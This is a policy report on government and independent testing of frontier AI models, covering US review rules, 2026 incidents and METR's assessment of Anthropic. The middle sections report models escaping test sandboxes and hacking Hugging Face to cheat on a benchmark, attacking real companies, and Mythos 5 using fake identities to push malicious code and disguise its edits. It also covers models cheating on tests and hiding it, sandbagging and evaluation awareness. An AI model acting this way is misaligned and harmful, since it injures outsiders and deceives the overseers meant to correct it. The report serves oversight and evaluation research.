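The review period would be far too short to judge whether a model is safe overall. Even if a laboratory trial were ready to start on the day a company handed over a model, participants would be only about halfway through their sessions when the review ended. CAISI could run such trials on older models and use the results to interpret quicker tests of new ones, but it would need a much larger budget.

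The 30 days also have to cover setup before the tests and any repairs after them. Staff have to install the model in a secure environment and find out why test runs fail, and METR's experience suggests that this takes days even without the framework's restrictions on access. If the tests then take two weeks, officials and the company have perhaps ten days left to agree on what the results mean, repair the safeguards and test them again. An agency that finds a serious problem in the fourth week will have to ask for more time, but the order does not provide for an extension.

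The benchmark will also need constant updating, because a classified test can become too easy as quickly as AISI's Zero Energy did. If most new models pass the threshold, it will no longer help officials decide which ones to review in full. Work on harder tests has to continue between reviews, and the 30-day period does not speed it up.

### Results and criteria that nobody outside can see

Under the framework, the NSA and the White House may receive evidence about a new model within weeks, while members of Congress, state legislators, most companies and the public may never receive it.

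Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the testing rules in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people access to government records, and then sued. The administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials wrote in a letter of 30 October that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and were withholding all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions.

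Some secrecy is justified, because if the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or not, and attackers might learn useful techniques. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish what kinds of ability trigger a review, how it chooses trusted partners and how long each review took. A company outside the August meetings needs to know roughly which models qualify so that it can plan for a review.

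Semafor suggests a less sinister explanation, that the government is silent because it does not yet have much of a method to disclose. This is plausible, given how new the framework is and how little money CAISI has. But it would be a different kind of problem, because companies and the public might assume that officials had examined a model thoroughly when they had only run a few early tests.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. AISI disclosed the setup error in its Zero Energy test, so readers could allow for it. Independent researchers have reanalysed METR's data and found errors that METR had missed or could not measure. A classified benchmark will also have faults, but only a few officials and the companies concerned will be able to notice them. The companies have much more reason to point out faults that make their models look dangerous than faults that make their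 models look safe.

Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This became a practical question for Britain in September.

### Proposals for a law

Congress has not made testing before release compulsory, though the idea has had some support inside the administration. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, but neither the May draft nor the signed order adopted this. Drug approval is a demanding standard because it requires evidence from trials in people. If AI developers had to provide the same kind of evidence, each model could wait a year or more, and most would be obsolete before approval. A compulsory review that took weeks would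 have to rely mainly on capability and safeguard tests.

Two bills introduced by August, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts to address some of the problems Conner describes. Conner wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. Under this proposal, the government would have to disclose any restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The more modest draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI a formal legal basis and more money.

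The Atlantic Council has a more detailed plan for separating testing from enforcement. CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict one only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. Before suspending a model that the public already uses, the government would have to find broad and continuing harm. It would send this finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

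These rules would have forced the government to explain the Fable 5 shutdown while it was still in effect. But the requirement of continuing harm may be too strict. If a test showed that a newly released model could reliably break into hospital networks, the government should not have to wait for an attack before acting. Requiring the government to show a serious and specific danger would avoid this problem and still demand evidence.

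As with AISI, companies might share less with CAISI if its findings could lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what companies volunteer. The government would need another way to learn that a model had crossed that threshold, such as its own tests after release or a legal duty to report.

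## What tests before release miss: the incidents of summer 2026

Testing a model before release can protect the public only if the model does no serious harm before then. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that models under test had attacked real people or organisations. All three were measuring hacking ability with the models' usual safeguards weakened or switched off, which testers do to find out the most a model can do.

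### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It trains and tests models in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. Many of these had no internet access, but the models could install software through a shared internal service. On 12 May an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task) left a note on this service for other agents. Two weeks later an agent used the service to reach the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately gradually came to use it as a message board to share discoveries.

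An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not understand its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents overloaded and crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board. Hacking tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

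The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. Stuck agents began looking for answers on outside services. Over several days from 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. The unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

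Much of the effort did not even help the agents cheat, since most of them already had the answer they needed. They carried on because they had read online that the benchmark also checks how a model found its answer, but OpenAI's version did not include that check.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security team received another alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

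### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests for similar incidents. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says they involved six runs and three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the incidents.

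The evaluation company Irregular had built the tests, each a capture-the-flag challenge with a fictional target. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access, although Claude was told in its instructions that they had none. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional one. In four runs it took credentials and got into a database, and each time it recognised that the system was real and continued.

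Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model obtained that company's credentials. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but it stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

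Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not reliably act as people intend. That fairly describes how the models got online, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. The newest of the three models behaved best, but the models faced different tasks, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

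Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 500 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that Anthropic ran later. A first filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing as serious beyond the original three incidents and one more. All four came from tests built by the same partner. The result is reassuring, although Claude may share some blind spots with the related models whose transcripts it reviewed.

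### Agents under test at AISI

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the incidents. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

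The other two actions came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going out of bounds, but agents sometimes went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

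AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Its monitoring picked up the activity after three days, much sooner than the company tests did:

| Tester | First known activity | Discovery | What led to the discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 26 May (unintended internet access) | 19 July | A security alert, after staff had missed earlier signs |
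| Anthropic | April | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | A security alert |

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments for AISI that recreated the situation in simulation. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. They also edited the summary to say the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make the attacks less frequent, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that an attack would harm real people and then went ahead. Models from other companies showed similar faults, though less prominently.

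These experiments were simulations, so the model was right to think that nobody would get hurt, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. In July, the same kind of reasoning had led it to target a real maintainer. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Anthropic responded that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but those systems would not help an outside tester that has to build its own monitoring.

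### Harm before any release

Government tests of every model shortly before release would have missed the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. The American framework's 30-day review has the same gap. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* had already listed internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers that can arise before public deployment.

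More cases came to light in September. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed failures to contain their models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics website in June.

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing company Apollo Research, argues for testing models during training, and OpenAI's investigation is good evidence for doing so. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the test infrastructure had become more common during the run, and that training had reinforced them. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. Regular tests during the run might have revealed both trends before the July evaluations, while the company could still change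 the training. A company that discovers such behaviour just before a launch has already spent the training budget and may have customers waiting.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that company safety policies already provide for some testing during training. Requiring outside testing at this stage would be harder. The model changes as training continues, so a result can be out of date within weeks. Testers would also need access to unfinished models, which companies guard closely. Periodic tests would not replace continuous monitoring, since the first note on OpenAI's message board appeared during an ordinary training run.

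AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, accepts that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. AISI proposes to work with developers and other technical authorities on the practices and controls it considers most urgent, which could later inform formal standards. It does not seek to make them compulsory, which is realistic for a body without legal powers, but a developer in a hurry could skip them.

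American agencies took a similar approach four days later. NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, summarised in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, to restrict network access tightly, and to carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run or an evaluation. Some states have separately made incident reporting compulsory.

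OpenAI has changed its process more substantially. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review before internal use and another before release. The company thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. The reviews come early enough to catch a problem like the one in May, but OpenAI conducts them itself.

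### Less time and limited access

Outside testers who once had weeks with an unreleased model may now get only days, and a company can also limit how many requests they send per hour. Each limit makes the other more restrictive. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. At that pace, AISI's eleven completed runs would have taken almost three weeks if done one after another. A tester with five days and enough capacity for only one run at a time could finish two runs.

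A tight limit on computation can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found that models solve more hacking tasks when given more computation, so a test will underestimate the threat if an attacker can use more than the tester could.

Each attempt at Zero Energy cost only a few hundred dollars, but AISI needed months to build the test. A government can pay for this work in advance, but it cannot build a missing test in a five-day window.

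Testers also have too few good tests. A task that nobody can solve gives almost no information about a model's abilities, and the incidents at OpenAI and AISI suggest that such tasks encourage models to break rules. Other tests are too simple. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November that single prompts and counts of refused requests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

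Where testing is voluntary, all of this depends on the developer's goodwill, because a company that can refuse access can also decide how long testers get, which version they see and how many requests they may send. Even if a law required access, someone would still have to specify a reasonable testing period and enough computing capacity. Otherwise, a company could comply while making the results nearly worthless.

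### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model that breaks into a simulated network can do so under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have needed more attempts, better tools or clearer instructions. Testers can at least calculate the uncertainty from a small number of attempts. If a model fails all n independent attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

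| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest compatible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

The tester who finished two runs in five days could therefore say very little. Even a 3% success rate might be enough for a persistent attacker.

Giving a model more attempts does not address the other reasons it might fail a test. Claude Mythos Preview failed to solve AISI's simulated industrial control system in April, but a stronger version solved it by May. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting this.

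Developers still need a way to argue that a model is not dangerous. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model is unable to do harm. These "inability" arguments form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They are more convincing if the model fails at easy parts of an attack despite generous help. A model that cannot complete the first step with full instructions is unlikely to complete all 32 steps alone. Once models pass the easier tests, as they now do in hacking, developers have to show instead that their safeguards work.

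Successful test results need checking too, because models cheat. AISI ran five leading models through 475 hacking runs each, and all five broke the rules in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training methods matter more than ability. When asked, the models described their conduct as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned cheating in their written reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

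### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, also weakens tests of how the model tends to behave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, or may behave the same either way. Anthropic's measure comes closer to showing whether awareness changes behaviour. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for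 three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

A made-up example shows how much weaker the evidence from a clean test result could be if a model recognises the tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would misbehave in real use. If the tests catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean result reduces that chance to about 2%. If they catch it only 20% of the time, because it usually recognises them and behaves well, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 17%. Repeating the same tests would not help much, because the model would probably recognise them again.

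A bad result still matters when the model suspects a test. A model that attacks a person it wrongly believes is simulated can do real damage, as Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package. Suspecting a test can therefore make one model behave better than it would in real use and another behave worse.

Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests like these, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the tests explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness is the reason, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

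One response is to rely less on tests and more on monitoring, in which another AI model reads an agent's actions and reasoning and can stop the agent. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release, some faster than AISI expected.

### What testers can still learn, and how they are adjusting

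Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the AISI incident showed why testing matters, because the institute caught the behaviour in versions of the models that were not available to the public, The Indian Express reported. He has a point, but the test itself made the behaviour possible by giving the agents internet access with safeguards missing. Testing before release has also had more ordinary successes. AISI has used it to identify dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

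Evaluators can also turn an incident into a new test. In September AISI reported on simulations that tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attempt unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain, as Mythos 5 had in July. Astra attempted them more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is useful evidence even though the attacks were simulated, because suspecting a test does not excuse a model's bad behaviour.

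Testers can deal with evaluation awareness more directly by running the same task with and without signs that it is a test, and comparing the results. A large difference would show that good behaviour in obvious tests is a poor guide to real use. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have suspected that both versions were tests.

To make the tests safer, AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

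AISI will also require a specific justification before it gives agents internet access. This would have prevented most of what happened in July. But real attackers use the internet, so a model without access may appear less capable than it is, and it may more easily recognise a sealed-off network as a test. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism with finer controls over which parts of the internet an agent can reach.

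## Outside evaluators inside a company: METR's 2026 review of Anthropic

Some of the models in the summer's incidents were never meant for release. A company can use such a model internally for months, even to help build its successor, and tests of the company's public products will not show how capable the model is.

Public trend lines leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI and METR normally plot a model at its release date, so a model that its developer holds back for three months appears three months late. In its review of Anthropic, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline by using the day when most employees got access to them, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

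Release dates also cannot show why progress speeds up. A company's models might be improving faster because it bought more chips, hired better researchers or had AI do more of the research. If AI is the reason, each better model could speed up work on the next one. Evaluators need internal records of computation, staffing and experiments to separate these causes.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

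METR had access to such records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

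METR mainly wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress.

Zvi quotes the report at length on the data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR. Their help made a short review possible, but METR therefore relied partly on the company to find and explain the evidence. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to.

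The results were unusually up to date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. METR published 85 days after its access began. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.7 in that period, much less than during the laboratory trial with novices.

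### About twice as fast

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

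The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated.

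The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration better than a doubling, since 1.1 would be hardly any acceleration. METR based its judgement partly on evidence that readers cannot see, and its team was not unanimous. According to Zvi, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI, rather than twice the old rate. This estimate of AI's share is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much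 was due to AI. One researcher told METR that AI made it practical to test ideas that had once taken a day or two each to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Researchers still do most of the work, with AI assisting them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff saw early signs that this could change soon. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it is not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

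Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number, estimating on average in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and developers in its 2025 trial had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Even if the employees were right, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing capacity. In a July note for METR (2026), a researcher guessed that individual researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for the overall pace of progress to double.

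### What METR could see but not show

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

| Evidence | Did METR see it? | What the public got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on Anthropic's capability index | Yes | Growth estimates, with data points for unreleased models |
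| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Yes | Redacted |
| Bottlenecks and forecasts | Yes | General conclusions, without the details |
| Interviews and staff polls | Yes | Summaries |
| Division of computation between capabilities and safety | No, because Anthropic dropped the planned check | No finding |

METR could publish its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that METR's conclusions depended on the missing evidence. METR acknowledges that readers still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

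The review greatly improved METR's access to evidence, which helps an evaluator reach the right answer, but did much less for publication, which lets other people check that answer. The limited publication matters more than usual here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Another team could reach a different conclusion from the same material.

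Access alone can still let outside evaluators correct what a company tells the public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR also read the private version, in which the company was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

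In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to update the public version.

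Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

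The roadmap argument is a reasonable basis for withholding technical details that a competitor could copy, but a weaker one for withholding the evidence from a government institute or a second team of reviewers who promise to keep it confidential. Zvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the company for the full report. Outsiders also cannot tell which redactions protect the public and which mainly protect Anthropic's business, a distinction that matters when the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

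### Companies' measurements of themselves

Companies can publish internal figures more often than an outside team can complete a review. In September 2026 Anthropic released three such measures. It reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work and that safety work used 6% of its research computation in one week. The third measure covered oversight of its AI agents.

OpenAI's November report measured something different: how often its agents succeeded without help, which was 46% of the time on two-to-four-hour tasks.

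These numbers do not show which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work, and it depends on what counts as "leading". OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that its researchers chose to hand over, so it could rise because the models improved or because staff learned which tasks suit the models. If a company is short of computing capacity for experiments, either number could also rise without the company developing better models any sooner.

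Easily counted quantities can mislead even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The July note for METR suggests several reasons. AI may write longer code to do the same job, and researchers may use it for minor programs that they would never have written themselves, worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. They may also produce some code for fun.

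Self-reported measures would be most useful if a company kept the definitions fixed, published the measures regularly and let someone else check them. The figure for safety computation, for example, covers one week, which may not be typical, and outsiders do not know how Anthropic classified work that improves both safety and capabilities. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computation between the two, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion.

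### From a single review to permanent evaluators

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, as part of his call for slower AI development. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine models during and after training. McCandlish says METR's acceleration review began well before this plan and is separate from it.

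Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun this work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably. The comparison below draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

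| | METR's acceleration review | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Eleven weeks | Ongoing | Four months |
| Team | About 2.5 full-time staff | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Selected data and about 15 interviews | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
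| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

On paper, METR's embedded team has much stronger publication rights than the acceleration review had. Anthropic cannot veto its findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed. Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

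Companies agreed to these terms only after negotiation. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and published in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies.

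OpenAI still controls much of what evaluators can learn. It can often approve research team members and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

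Companies' power to choose their evaluators is a bigger problem for METR than payment. Donations fund METR's work, so it has no fee to lose if it criticises a company, but it may lose access. METR acknowledges that it could lose access because it is willing to criticise redactions. It also disclosed that a member of its review team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

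Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The first objection has some force. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. However, METR did publicly challenge the wording of Anthropic's risk report. The other two objections are harder to answer. METR has about 30 staff, so the six at Anthropic are a fifth of the organisation, and teams of that size at five companies would take its entire staff.

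Short visits by small teams also limit what evaluators can check. Two METR staff and another outside researcher had six days on site when they investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank, unlike an AI company, does not choose its supervisors and cannot send them away. So far, AI companies have made only promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

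A legislature could turn such promises into a legal duty. It could make evaluators more independent by charging developers a levy and having a public body assign the evaluators. The law would also have to define the minimum access and the permitted redactions, and could require companies to give a regulator the unredacted report. The regulator could then check conclusions like METR's without giving competitors useful information. The United States is in the best position to impose this because most of the leading developers are there. Britain would face the same difficulty as it does with compulsory testing by AISI.

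Government evaluators would not necessarily tell the public more, given the secrecy of the American testing framework. They might also lose the kind of voluntary help that Anthropic's two specialists gave METR, a risk AISI would also face if its tests became compulsory.

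## The argument in California over how much evidence a law needs

In 2024 California's legislature tried to make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. Senate Bill 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report dangerous incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because he thought it lacked enough evidence. Researchers were already arguing about how strong the evidence of a danger has to be before a government regulates, and what the government should do when the companies it wants to regulate hold much of that evidence.

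### What SB 1047 would have required

The State Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had already softened it in response to industry advice, for example by dropping a plan for a new Frontier Model Division.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

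Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety plan. Before putting the model to use, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally except for training and evaluation. The bill would therefore have covered models used only inside the company, which tests before release miss.

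An outside auditor would have checked compliance once a year, with a legal right to see the unredacted documents it needed. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

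### Newsom's objections

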